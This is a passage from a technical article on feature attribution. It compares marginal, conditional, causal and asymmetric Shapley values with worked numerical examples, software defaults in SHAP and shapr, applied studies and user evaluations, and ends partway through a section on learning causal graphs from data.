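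*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) makes a related criticism of how credit is assigned to features that the model does use. For f = x1 + x2 + x1·x2 with correlated features, the formula for x1's conditional Shapley value includes the squares of x1 and x2, although the model has no squared terms.

Defenders of conditional values accept this but interpret the credit differently. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which mainly uses conditional values, describes them as reflecting the information a feature carries about the model's output, rather than its place in the formula. On this view, a barometer reading deserves credit for the output of a storm model that uses only air pressure, because the reading largely predicts that output.

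Conditional Shapley values can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, which can be useful in an audit. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model did not include body mass index, but body mass index still got substantial conditional credit because it is correlated with the features in the model. They suggest using this to detect a model that depends on a sensitive feature through its correlates, though they add that a simple correlation analysis could find such features too. Marginal values are suited to checking whether a lender's formula contains the sensitive feature, while conditional values can help show whether the lender's decisions vary with it.

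### Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum's causal argument

Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal replacement is justified in its own right, not just as a convenient approximation. In their view, an explanation of an algorithm should show how much each input is responsible for the output, which depends on what happens when somebody sets that input. Setting the inputs in S does not affect the other inputs, so those keep their usual joint distribution, including any correlations among them. The expected output is then the average of f with the inputs in S fixed and the rest drawn from the data without regard to the values in S, which is the marginal v(S).

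Conditional replacement, by contrast, uses the value of X1 as evidence about X2. Janzing and colleagues give an example with f = x1 and two features that are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. When both are 1, conditional values credit each feature with 0.25, while marginal values give x1 the whole 0.5. Janzing and colleagues therefore advise against "improving" SHAP with better conditional estimates, and name the work of Aas and colleagues as an example of such an attempt.

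Their experiments have the same weakness as those of Aas and colleagues, but favor marginal values instead. They used linear models and took the correct credit for a feature to be its coefficient times its distance from the average. This is the formula for marginal values, so marginal values were bound to appear most accurate.

Lundberg came to accept this reinterpretation of his own shortcut. In the GitHub thread *TreeSHAP is not exact*, he explained why no method can avoid the trade-off. Suppose two inputs are perfectly correlated and the model uses only one. On realistic rows, both predict the output equally well. Without reading the model's code, the only way to find out which one it uses is to test it on rows that break the correlation, and those rows are unrealistic by definition. A method that avoids such rows will give some of the credit to the input the model doesn't use.

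### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues, including Lundberg, propose choosing between marginal and conditional Shapley values according to the purpose of the explanation, and they tested one case for each. For the refused loan applicant, they trained a logistic regression, a linear model of the log odds of default, on data from the lender LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to their averages, starting with the highest. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when they used marginal rankings than when they used conditional ones.

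The result follows from arithmetic, because a feature's marginal value in a linear model is exactly the amount by which the output falls when the feature moves to its average. No other ranking can do better. The result still confirms that marginal values answer the applicant's question if the applicant can change one feature without changing others.

Chen and colleagues took the measured activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They trained a lasso on these data and ranked the genes by the average absolute size of their Shapley values, once using marginal values and once using conditional values. At every cutoff, the conditional ranking contained more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking. Conditional values give some credit to genes that the lasso ignored but that are correlated with the genes it used.

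An *elastic net* gave a similar benefit with less computation. It adds a penalty on the squared coefficients to the lasso, which leads it to spread weight over correlated genes. Marginal values for an elastic net were about as good at finding the genes as conditional values for the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. A researcher who wants to learn about the world and can choose the model may therefore do better to change the model than the explanation, but an auditor who has to explain somebody else's model doesn't have this option.

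### Rozenfeld's attempt to settle the dispute

Rozenfeld rejects this division of labor. He argues that analysts should avoid conditional values for correlated features altogether, because those values mix two incompatible causal explanations.

If X1 causes X2 and we count only the orders in which the cause comes before the effect, X1 gets 1.9 and X2 gets −0.4. If X2 causes X1 instead, X1 gets 0.55 and X2 gets 0.95. Averaging the two cases gives the conditional values, 1.225 and 0.275. Rozenfeld says the conditional method in effect treats correlated features as if they caused each other, confusing correlation with causation. Marginal values ignore any causal relations among the features and count only the direct path from each input to the output, which certainly exists.

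This is a good argument against reading a conditional value as a feature's effect, but a weaker one against reading it as the information that feature provides. Learning that X1 is 1 changes what one should expect of X2, whichever causes the other. Rozenfeld assumes that explanation is ultimately about causes, which is the point in dispute.

He also considers the weakness of marginal values only a practical problem, caused by sparse data or a model that extrapolates badly, and thinks analysts can often fix it at least partly. He leaves the fixes to later work. The problem can be serious. For example, the Boston housing regression made very large errors on shuffled rows, and marginal Shapley values would average over the same kind of predictions.

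The field hasn't settled on one definition since. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional definition standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) also favors it, but notes that recent releases of widely used software default to marginal values.

### What "interventional" means in software

SHAP's "interventional" option for tree models uses marginal replacement. It intervenes on some of the model's inputs and fills in the rest from a table of background cases, for which the documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows. It does not account for causal effects between features, such as the effect of salary on savings or of season on temperature. Users could easily think it does, because the option is described in the documentation as handling dependencies between features by the rules of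 causal inference, with a reference to Janzing and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also use "interventional" to mean marginal replacement.

A second option, "tree_path_dependent", needs no background table. It weights the branches of each tree by the number of training cases that went down them. Sarpong and Commey describe this as a kind of conditional expectation, but the results can be far from the true conditional values. TreeSHAP had an error of 1.181 in the simulation by Aas and colleagues.

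Since version 0.47 the default has been "auto", which chooses the "interventional" option if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent one otherwise. Two analysts who explain the same prediction of the same model with the default settings can therefore get different credits for correlated features if only one of them supplies background data. A report of SHAP values should name the option and the background data. Analysts who want conditional values need other software, such as the shapr package, which grew out of the work of Aas and colleagues.

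## What do causal Shapley values change?

Causal Shapley values use the same formula as marginal and conditional ones, but they draw the unknown features from their distribution after an intervention sets the known ones. In the running case, if X1 causes X2, the three features get causal values of 1.45, 0.05 and 1, compared with marginal values of 1, 0.5 and 1 and conditional values of 1.225, 0.275 and 1. If a hidden factor causes both X1 and X2, the causal values equal the marginal ones. Unlike the other two kinds, causal values therefore require the analyst to specify why the features correlate before computing them.

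### Changing an input or changing the world

Janzing and colleagues intervene on the numbers entered into an algorithm, which leads to marginal replacement. Heskes and colleagues intervene on the real features, on the grounds that people explain events by their causes. In *Causal Shapley values for interpretable machine learning*, a master's thesis from the same project, Sijben (2020) describes the goal as the effect of the real-world features on the model's output. This includes a feature's effects through other inputs, but not correlations due to a shared cause.

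Suppose the bank's model uses savings and ignores salary, and that people with higher salaries save more as a result. Changing the salary on the application form doesn't change the model's output, so the marginal Shapley value of salary is zero. But a person who had earned a higher salary for years would have more savings, which would change the output. Salary therefore gets a nonzero causal Shapley value, which is useful to someone who wants to know how the applicant's circumstances led to the decision.

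The causal value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and marks an intervention that sets the features in S to their values in the case being explained and lets the other features follow from their own causes. The average prediction that results is v(S). Causal Shapley values change only v, so they keep all four properties of ordinary Shapley values.

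For the running case, let X1 cause X2. Setting X1 to 1 raises the average of X2 to 0.9, so v is 1.9, as with conditional replacement. Setting X2 to 0.5 does nothing to X1, whose average stays at 0, so v is 0.5, as with marginal replacement. Setting both gives 1.5. If X1 comes first, it contributes 1.9 and X2 contributes 1.5 − 1.9 = −0.4. If X2 comes first, it contributes 0.5 and X1 contributes 1. The averages are

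X1: (1.9 + 1) / 2 = 1.45

X2: (−0.4 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.05

and X3 contributes 1 in every order, for a total of 2.5.

X2 gets almost no credit, even though model A gives it the same weight as X1, because two effects nearly cancel. Its value of 0.5 is above its overall average of 0, which raises the prediction by 0.5, but below the 0.9 expected when X1 is 1, which lowers the prediction by 0.4.

### Direct and indirect effects

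Setting a feature can change the prediction in two ways. The model responds to the new value itself, and it also responds to other features that have changed as a result. Heskes and colleagues separate the two by adding an intermediate step. Let S be the features that come before feature j in some order. Instead of going straight from v(S) to v(S with j), first put the value of j into the model but keep drawing the remaining features as if nobody had set j. Call the average prediction at this point m. Then

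direct effect = m − v(S)

indirect effect = v(S with j) − m.

For each order of the features, the direct and indirect effects of feature j add up to its contribution. Averaging each effect over all orders splits j's Shapley value into a direct and an indirect part.

In the running case, v starts at 0. When X1 comes first, putting x1 = 1 into the model while X2 keeps its average of 0 gives m = 1, so the direct effect is 1. Letting X2 change in response to X1 raises the average prediction to 1.9, so the indirect effect is 0.9. When X2 comes first, X1 still has a direct effect of 1, but its indirect effect is zero because X2 is already fixed. Averaged over the two orders, X1 has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 0.45. X2 has no indirect effect in either order because setting it doesn't change X1.

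The same split works for the other kinds of Shapley value. Marginal values have no indirect part, because marginal replacement never lets the remaining features respond. For model A, if X1 causes X2, the parts are:

| Kind of Shapley value | X1 direct | X1 indirect | X2 direct | X2 indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.775 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.225 |
| Causal | 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 |
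| Asymmetric causal | 1 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0 |

Conditional values give X2 an "indirect effect" of 0.225 through X1, although X2 does not influence X1. This part appears because X2 helps predict X1. The last row uses only the ordering in which X1 comes before X2.

Heskes and colleagues say that causal Shapley values explain a feature's total effect, but a feature's value need not equal that effect. Setting X1 to 1 raises model A's average prediction by 1.9, while the causal Shapley value of X1 is 1.45. In half of the orders, X2 is set before X1, which blocks the indirect path, so only half of the indirect effect counts. An analyst who wants to know how much setting X1 alone changes the average prediction should report v({X1}) − v(∅) = 1.9, which doesn't require Shapley values.

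### Four causal stories for the same data

The causal diagram matters most when it can't be inferred from the data, as with the four structures that have the same joint distribution. To make their differences clear, Heskes and colleagues use a linear model that ignores X1 and multiplies X2 by a constant.

- In a *chain*, X1 causes X2. X1 could be the season and X2 the temperature, with a model that predicts bike rentals from the temperature.
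- In a *fork*, X2 causes X1. X2 is now the season and X1 the temperature, and the model predicts hotel occupancy from the season.
- With a *shared cause*, a hidden factor affects both. X1 could be obesity and X2 sleep apnea, with a model that predicts hours of sleep.
- With *mutual influence*, obesity and sleep apnea each make the other worse.

The general formulas are easier to compare with numbers. Take the model f = 2·x2 + x3 and the case x = (1, 0.5, 1), for which it predicts 2. X3 always gets a credit of 1, so X1 and X2 have a total of 1 to share. Each cell gives the credit of X1 and then that of X2:

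| Kind of Shapley value | Chain | Fork | Shared cause | Mutual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Conditional | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Asymmetric conditional | 1.8, −0.8 | 0, 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Causal | 0.9, 0.1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Asymmetric causal | 1.8, −0.8 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.9, 0.1 |

In the only three patterns that occur, X2 gets all the credit, shares the indirect effect equally with X1, or loses the whole indirect effect to X1. The indirect effect is 2 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, because setting X1 to 1 raises the average of X2 by 0.9 and the model multiplies X2 by 2.

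Marginal values don't change across the four structures, and neither do conditional values, because neither method uses the diagram. Heskes and colleagues object to conditional values for the fork and the shared cause, where this method gives X1 a credit of 0.9. Changing the temperature doesn't change the season, and if a genetic predisposition causes both excess weight and sleep apnea, losing weight doesn't cure sleep apnea. Asymmetric conditional values are right about the fork but can't distinguish a shared cause from mutual influence, because neither structure determines which feature should come first. Causal values treat the shared cause like the fork, and mutual influence like a chain that runs in both directions.

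Their argument against marginal values relies on norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. According to this theory, people explain an event by comparing it with a more normal alternative. Marginal values compare a 13-degree day with temperatures over the whole year, so they give the temperature the same explanation in winter and fall, although 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for fall. This is a good reason to take the season into account, but it isn't a reason to choose conditional or causal values over the other, because both do so when season causes temperature.

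Model A uses both features, so it gives a fuller picture of how much the choice of structure matters:

| Why X1 and X2 correlate | Causal values of X1, X2, X3 | Asymmetric causal values of X1, X2, X3 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 causes X2 | 1.45, 0.05, 1 | 1.9, −0.4, 1 |
| X2 causes X1 | 0.775, 0.725, 1 | 0.55, 0.95, 1 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 1, 0.5, 1 | 1, 0.5, 1 |
| Each influences the other | 1.225, 0.275, 1 | 1.225, 0.275, 1 |

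The causal credit of X2 ranges from 0.05 to 0.725 for the same model, data and prediction. X1 and X2 together still get 1.5 in every row, so here too an analyst who doesn't know the causal structure can report the pair's total.

### Computing the values from partial knowledge

Few analysts can draw a complete causal diagram of their features. The algorithm by Heskes and colleagues needs only a rough one:

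1. Divide the features into groups and put the groups in causal order. Features that the analyst can't put in order go into the same group.
2. For each group with several features, say why its members correlate beyond what the earlier groups account for. The choices are a hidden shared cause, which they call confounding, and mutual influence, which they call interaction.
3. For each set S of known features, go through the groups in causal order and draw values for the unknown features. The draw depends on the values in the groups that cause this one. If the members of the group influence each other, it also depends on the known features within the group.
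4. Put each completed case into the model and average the predictions to get v(S).
5. Combine the values of v(S) with the usual Shapley formula.

Such a diagram, with arrows between groups and undirected links inside them, is a *causal chain graph*. The theorem behind step 3 expresses the effect of setting features through ordinary conditional distributions, which the analyst can estimate from data:

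When the known features are set by intervention, the distribution of the unknown features is a product over all groups of features: P(unknown | do(known)) = ∏ P(unknown features in the group | features in the causing groups). Each factor also conditions on the known features in its own group, but only if the features in that group interact.

The proof uses Pearl's rules for converting interventions into observations. Setting a feature has no effect on earlier groups, so their values are drawn without regard to it. For later groups, setting a feature is equivalent to observing it, as long as no hidden factor affects both groups. Within a group, the effect of setting a feature depends on why the features are correlated. If they share a hidden cause, setting one breaks its link with the others, but if they influence each other, setting one changes the rest.

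Marginal and conditional Shapley values are special cases of causal Shapley values. When all the features are in one group, the formula gives marginal values if they share a hidden cause and conditional values if they influence one another. Heskes and colleagues therefore see choosing either kind as making a causal assumption about the world. Janzing and colleagues wouldn't accept this for marginal values, because their argument concerns only an algorithm's inputs.

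The formula still requires an estimate of each conditional distribution. Heskes and colleagues assume that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution and estimate its means and correlations from the training data. This makes sampling easy, but the assumption fits few real data sets. Under a normal distribution, the average of each unknown feature changes linearly with the known features, and the distribution cannot represent categories such as a borrower's occupation.

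The formula and the pseudocode in their supplement also differ slightly. If a hidden cause links three features and somebody sets one, the other two should stay correlated, because nobody has set them. The pseudocode loses that correlation by drawing each one separately. This makes no difference for a model that only adds up its features, but it can for a model with interactions.

The shapr package, which earlier supported only conditional values, now includes all of these variants. *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, Olsen's guide to the package, explains how to choose among them with three settings: the causal order of the groups, whether each group has confounding, and whether to use asymmetric values. The original code for causal values worked only with the normal distribution. Olsen's version adds several alternatives, including one based on decision trees and one based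 on a neural network.

Causal values take longer to compute than conditional values because each set S may need a chain of draws. Olsen timed the package on 144 explained cases with six features or groups of features, which gives 64 sets. Conditional values took 4.8 seconds and causal values took 15.4. Asymmetric causal values took 1.5 seconds because only 12 of the sets respect the causal order. These times are short, but the number of sets doubles with each added feature.

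Partial diagrams have been enough for some applied work. In the talk *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, Bucur, one of the method's developers, mentions research on socioeconomic conditions and the spread of COVID-19 that considered three plausible partial diagrams instead of settling on one. Some rival methods, such as *Causal SHAP* (2025), try to learn the diagram from the data.

### Two days at 13 degrees

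Heskes and colleagues tried their method on data about bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. The seven features were the number of days since the start of 2011, a sine and a cosine that encode the time of year, the temperature, the "feels like" temperature, the wind speed and the humidity. They trained boosted trees on a random 80% of the days and explained the predictions for the rest.

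Their diagram put the day count first, then a group of two seasonal variables, then a group of four weather variables. They assumed a hidden shared cause for the seasonal group. They assumed mutual influence within the weather group because they did not know how to represent the relations within it. To compute v when only the cosine is known, the algorithm draws a day count from its overall distribution, draws a sine given that day count, and then draws all four weather variables given the day count, sine and cosine.

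The choice in step 2 is awkward for the seasonal group. The sine and cosine are two coordinates of one point on a circle, so each nearly determines the other. Drawing the sine independently of the cosine produces times of year that don't exist. Assuming mutual influence would hardly help, because the two have almost no linear correlation over whole years, so a normal distribution treats them as nearly independent. It seems better to treat them as one feature called season, which shapr allows.

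Marginal values attributed the predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal values gave the season much more credit for high rentals in summer and low rentals in winter. The researchers then compared two days in 2012 with similar temperatures. For a day in early October, at 13 degrees Celsius, the model predicted 6,117 rentals, which is fairly low for October. For December 3, at 13.27 degrees, it predicted 6,241, which is high for December. Marginal values gave nearly the same explanation for both days. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season, and causal values divided it between season and temperature, in different proportions on the two days.

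Heskes and colleagues consider the causal explanation the most sensible of the three, but they left ordinary conditional values out of this comparison. Olsen repeated the analysis with conditional values included and found them extremely similar to the causal values on both days. The example therefore supports taking the season into account, but not choosing causal values over conditional ones.

The formula for linear models suggests why the causal and conditional values agree in the bike study. If X1 causes X2, the two values of X1 differ by ½ × b1 × α × x2, where b1 is the model's coefficient for X1 and α × x2 is the average of X1 given x2. In model A the difference is ½ × 1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, the gap between 1.45 and 1.225. If the model doesn't use X1, the difference is zero, as the chain column shows for f = 2·x2 + x3. In the bike study, the small marginal values for season suggest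 that season affects the model's predictions little except through the weather, so the difference was probably small. Causal and conditional values differ more when the model uses both a cause and its effect directly, and when a hidden factor produces the correlation.

Whether the marginal explanation is worse also depends on the question being asked. If the question is what the model did, and the model mostly responds to temperature, two days with almost equal temperatures should get almost equal explanations. Marginal values don't reflect how unusual 13 degrees is in December, but the model may not use that information.

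### Counting only the orders in which causes come first

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2020) uses causal knowledge differently. It keeps conditional replacement but drops the orders in which an effect comes before its cause. In the running case, where X1 causes X2, three of the six orders remain, which gives the values 1.9, −0.4 and 1 in the table above.

Frye and colleagues object to the symmetry property. If one feature completely determines another, as date of birth determines age on a given day, both carry the same information about the output, so symmetry gives them equal credit. An analyst who knows which is the cause may prefer to give it all the credit. Asymmetric values allow this and keep efficiency, linearity and the dummy property. Even if the analyst knows only that one feature precedes another, the method can drop the feature orderings that violate this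 and average over the rest.

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which included education, marital status and occupation. Sex had a fairly small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the network uses. About 3 percentage points of the network's 85% accuracy were attributed to sex, which is more than it seems because always guessing the more common class would be right 76% of the time.

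The analyst can also reverse the order to measure what a feature adds once its effects are known. Frye and colleagues use this to test for unfair discrimination. In their college admissions example, women and men apply to different departments, and some departments are more competitive. If department is a legitimate reason for a difference in admission rates, the analyst reveals it first. Any credit gender then gets comes from other paths, which may be unfair.

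Heskes and colleagues argue that analysts can use causal knowledge without asymmetry, because interventional replacement already includes it. The two choices are independent, so an analyst can also compute asymmetric causal values, as in the tables above. Which version they prefer depends on the situation. Some psychological research suggests that people give most of the credit to the first cause in a sequence, which favors the asymmetric version when the order in time is clear. Another tradition, going back to the philosopher David Lewis, holds that people judge causes by imagining several possible scenarios, which is closer to averaging over all orders, as symmetric values do.

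Asymmetric values also have a discontinuity that causal ones lack. Suppose the features are two independent coin flips, and a model outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The average output is ½. One coin alone reveals nothing about the output, so whichever coin comes second gets all the credit. When the output is 1, averaging over both orders gives each coin ¼. If the analyst then adds an arrow of zero strength from the first coin to the second, the asymmetric values jump to 0 and ½, although neither the data nor the model has changed. Symmetric causal values stay at ¼ each. Heskes and colleagues confirmed the jump by training 100 neural networks on 100 cases each for every arrow strength they tried.

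### Genes and tumor stage

Asymmetric values are most useful when the analyst knows the order of the main features but not how the others relate to them. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cancer research. Doctors already use the tumor's stage to predict whether a cancer will return, and adding gene data often improves the prediction only slightly. The genes may still matter more than this suggests, because their activity may affect the stage, which would then carry part of their influence.

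The researchers used data on 845 patients with colorectal cancer, of whom 253 relapsed or had another recorded event. The features were the activity of 500 genes, a standard molecular subtype based on gene activity, tumor stage and site, and the patient's age and gender. They trained a random forest on 676 patients and tested it on the other 169. They measured accuracy with the *C-index*, roughly the share of pairs of patients whom the model ranks correctly by time to relapse, so guessing scores 0.5.

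The full model scored 0.754, and a model trained without any gene data scored 0.731. By refitting importance, the genes were therefore worth only 0.023. The researchers then used Shapley values to divide the accuracy itself among the features, instead of a single prediction. They assumed that genes come before tumor stage and left the order of the other features open:

| Feature | Conditional | Asymmetric conditional |
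|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumor stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Gender | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Tumor site | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Each column adds up to 0.254, the full model's advantage over guessing. The genes get the most credit with either kind of Shapley value, and the asymmetric version increases their lead over tumor stage.

The increase from 0.130 to 0.173 results from the assumed order, which credits the genes first for information they share with the stage, and isn't a new finding about the genes. More than half of the increase, 0.023 of 0.043, went to a summary that the researchers had made by training a random forest to predict the stage from the genes. Whether 0.173 is the better number depends on how certain the order is. The order is very plausible for inherited gene variants, which exist before any tumor. It is less clear for gene activity in a tumor,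 since a growing tumor may also change which genes are active.

van de Wiel and colleagues considered causal values and chose not to use them. Causal values would require knowing whether the correlations with age, gender and tumor site come from hidden causes or from mutual influence. In clinical data, researchers often don't know, and the truth may be a mixture. Asymmetric values with conditional replacement don't ask for this choice. The price is that they can't distinguish the two possibilities either, and the researchers warn against giving asymmetric values a causal interpretation without further assumptions.

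In the simplest case, a causal interpretation does hold. For a linear model with one gene and one measure of disease, where the gene affects the disease and nothing else links them, the asymmetric value of the gene is

x_gene × (b_gene + b_disease × γ),

where γ is the effect of the gene on the disease. This is the gene's total effect, direct and indirect. In the running case it is 1 × (1 + 1 × 0.9) = 1.9. Adding a third, correlated feature breaks this simple relationship, because in some orders that feature comes before the gene and takes part of the credit.

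### What users make of them

The argument for causal Shapley values rests largely on how people think, but there is little evidence about users, and it is indirect. Heskes and colleagues themselves called for user studies to test whether the explanations meet practitioners' needs.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of Shapley variants with users, excluded causal values because the assumptions and extra models they need often don't fit systems that must respond within milliseconds. It tested eight other variants with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases. For each case, participants saw a model's risk score, sometimes with an explanation, and decided whether the case was risky.

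None of the eight variants made participants' decisions more accurate than showing no explanation, but several made participants more confident. With conditional values, the odds of reporting higher confidence were about 1.6 times as high as without an explanation, while marginal values had no clear effect. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues consider this a warning sign, because confidence that rises without accuracy can lead people to rely too much on a system. Participants gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws each missing feature separately and so ignores all correlations. This is some evidence against the idea that people find explanations more natural when they account for how features depend on each other, although most analysts see few details of how a score is calculated.

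*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in which counselors at a public employment service received a model's predictions of which job seekers were at risk of long-term unemployment. Some counselors also saw SHAP explanations, and they made worse decisions when the explanation displayed a feature about which they already held a conflicting belief. The researchers think the display drew attention to that feature and away from others. The experiment used ordinary SHAP values, but causal Shapley values could have the same problem, since a counselor may disagree with the causal diagram used to compute them.

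The most favorable result comes from *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), a study of systems that make a sequence of decisions. Participants preferred explanations based on causal reasoning to ones from simpler rules of thumb. But the explanations weren't Shapley values, and people may prefer an explanation without making better decisions with it. A direct test would show people marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values for the same predictions, with a causal diagram they accept, and measure whether the causal values help them predict the effect of a change more accurately.

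## What happens if the causal graph is wrong or incomplete?

If the *causal graph* (the diagram of causes and effects) is wrong, causal Shapley values still add up correctly, so the output doesn't show the mistake. In the running case, x = (1, 0.5, 1), the causal values of X1 and X2 are 1.45 and 0.05 if X1 causes X2. If the analyst reverses the arrow, they become 0.775 and 0.725, and X2 goes from seeming hardly to matter to seeming about as important as X1.

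### Why the data can't settle the direction

Suppose one program draws X1 and then computes X2 as 0.9·X1 plus an independent remainder with a variance of 0.19. Another program draws X2 and then computes X1 as 0.9·X2 plus an independent remainder with the same variance. Both produce normally distributed features with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Means, variances and correlations determine a normal distribution, so no sample, however large, can show which program produced it.

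Recording X3 and Y as well doesn't reveal which way the arrow between X1 and X2 points. Many algorithms that learn graphs from data test which variables are independent. For example, X1 and X3 are independent, so neither causes the other. But X1 and X2 are dependent whichever way the arrow points, and the two possible graphs imply all the same independences. Statisticians call such graphs *Markov equivalent*. *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (2025) points out that, even with perfect independence tests, these algorithms usually return a collection of graphs rather than one. An analyst who picks one of them and estimates effects from it is likely to get faulty estimates.

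An experiment would show whether X1 causes X2, since setting X1 would change X2 only if it does. Researchers can sometimes infer the direction without an experiment if the data aren't normally distributed. In a linear model without hidden causes, predicting the effect from the cause leaves an error that is independent of the cause. If the noise isn't normal, predicting the cause from the effect leaves an error that depends on the effect. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, used an algorithm based on this difference to recover graphs from simulated data.

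The formulas for linear models give the size of the error. If the features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, reversing the arrow changes the causal value of X1 by

½ × ρ × (b2·x1 + b1·x2),

where b1 and b2 are the model's coefficients. In the running case this is ½ × 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.675. With a correlation of 0.1 it would be only 0.075. Heskes and colleagues trained a neural network to tell healthy people from patients with mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's disease, using seven features that depended on each other only weakly. The causal values were quite similar to the marginal ones, which need no graph. For linear models, the graph therefore matters most when the features are strongly correlated.

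Asymmetric causal values are twice as sensitive here. Reversing the arrow reduces the value of X1 from 1.9 to 0.55.

### An arrow of almost no strength

Asymmetric values can also change a great deal when the correlation is close to zero. In the example with two coins and a model that outputs 1 if they differ, adding an arrow of zero strength between the coins changes their values from ¼ and ¼ to 0 and ½.

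Heskes and colleagues also worked out what happens when the arrow has some strength. Suppose the coins match 55% of the time, so the average output is 0.45. Both coins show 0, so the model outputs 0, and the credits have to add up to −0.45:

| Why the coins match more often | Causal values | Asymmetric causal values |
|---|---|---|
| The first coin influences the second | −0.25, −0.20 | 0, −0.45 |
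| The second coin influences the first | −0.20, −0.25 | −0.45, 0 |
| A hidden factor influences both | −0.225, −0.225 | −0.225, −0.225 |

Two independent coins often match in 55 of 100 tosses, so an analyst who sees 55 matches in 100 cases couldn't tell whether the coins are linked. The choice of graph changes a coin's credit by at most 0.05 with symmetric causal Shapley values, but with asymmetric values it determines which coin gets all the credit.

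### Hidden causes

A graph can also be wrong because it omits a cause. Suppose X1 is salary and X2 is savings, both standardized, with a correlation of 0.9. People who earn more can save more, but wealthy parents may also help their children into well-paid jobs and give them money. If raising salary by 1 increases savings by c on average, then c of the correlation comes from salary's effect on savings, and the remaining 0.9 − c comes from the parents' wealth.

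Setting X1 to 1 raises model A's average prediction to 1 + c, and setting X2 to 0.5 raises it to 0.5. The causal values are therefore

X1: 1 + c/2

X2: 0.5 − c/2.

If c is 0.9, these are 1.45 and 0.05, as before. If c is 0.3, they are 1.15 and 0.35, and if c is 0, they are 1 and 0.5. The data show only the total of 0.9, and more cases wouldn't separate its two parts. Statisticians say that c is not *identifiable*, because different values of c can produce exactly the same data. If the parents' wealth were the only hidden cause, data on it would let the analyst estimate c by comparing people whose parents are equally wealthy.

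Heskes and colleagues acknowledge that some causal questions may be unanswerable from the data even if the analyst knows the full causal graph. Their algorithm always returns an answer because it allows only clear-cut cases. It assumes that c is 0.9 if the analyst puts salary before savings, and 0 if the analyst puts both in one group with a hidden cause. The true value may lie anywhere between the two, or even outside this range if the parents' wealth affects salary and savings in opposite directions.

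### Explaining the outcome instead of the model

Researchers have studied identifiability most closely for a related method. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, define *do-Shapley values* by replacing the model's output with the real outcome:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)].

Jung and colleagues give the example of a video streaming company that wants to know how sales calls, discounts and reported bugs contribute to keeping customers. The company can't set its customers' behavior to any value and observe the result, as it could with the inputs of a fitted model, so it has to estimate the effects from past data and a causal graph. Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only ones that meet four requirements, one of which is that a feature with no causal influence on the outcome must get zero.

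In the running example, model A equals the true relationship, so do-Shapley values and causal Shapley values agree. They differ for the less accurate model f = 2·x1 + x3. If X1 causes X2, the causal values for this model are 2, 0 and 1, because the model ignores X2. The do-Shapley values are still 1.45, 0.05 and 1, because they depend on how the features cause Y, which doesn't change with the model. A bank that wants to reduce defaults therefore needs the do-Shapley values.

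Hidden causes are a greater threat to do-Shapley values, because features may share them with the outcome as well as with each other. Jung and colleagues show that the data and the graph determine the values if no hidden cause, or chain of hidden causes, connects any variable to something it directly influences. Salary and savings fail this condition. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) proved in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that it is enough to check whether the effect of setting each feature alone is identifiable. With 20 features, this takes 20 checks, even though the Shapley formula uses more than a million sets of features. Previously, an analyst could discover an unidentifiable set late in the computation and have to discard all the work.

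If a check fails, the analyst needs stronger assumptions or an *instrumental variable*. For salary and savings, the instrument could be a lottery that awards pay raises, because it changes salary at random and affects savings only through salary.

All these checks take the graph as given. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) also assumes a known graph, and allows hidden causes only if the values remain identifiable. The true graph is rarely known for real data, so Witter and colleagues learned graphs from the data and treated them as true when they tested their algorithm. This is reasonable for measuring speed and numerical accuracy, but it can't show how wrong the values become when the graph is wrong, which they suggest as future work.

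### Learning the graph from data

*Causal SHAP* uses a learned graph to explain predictions:

1. The *PC algorithm*, which takes its name from its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are independent, either overall or among cases that are alike in some of the other variables. It then turns links into arrows where the pattern of independence allows.
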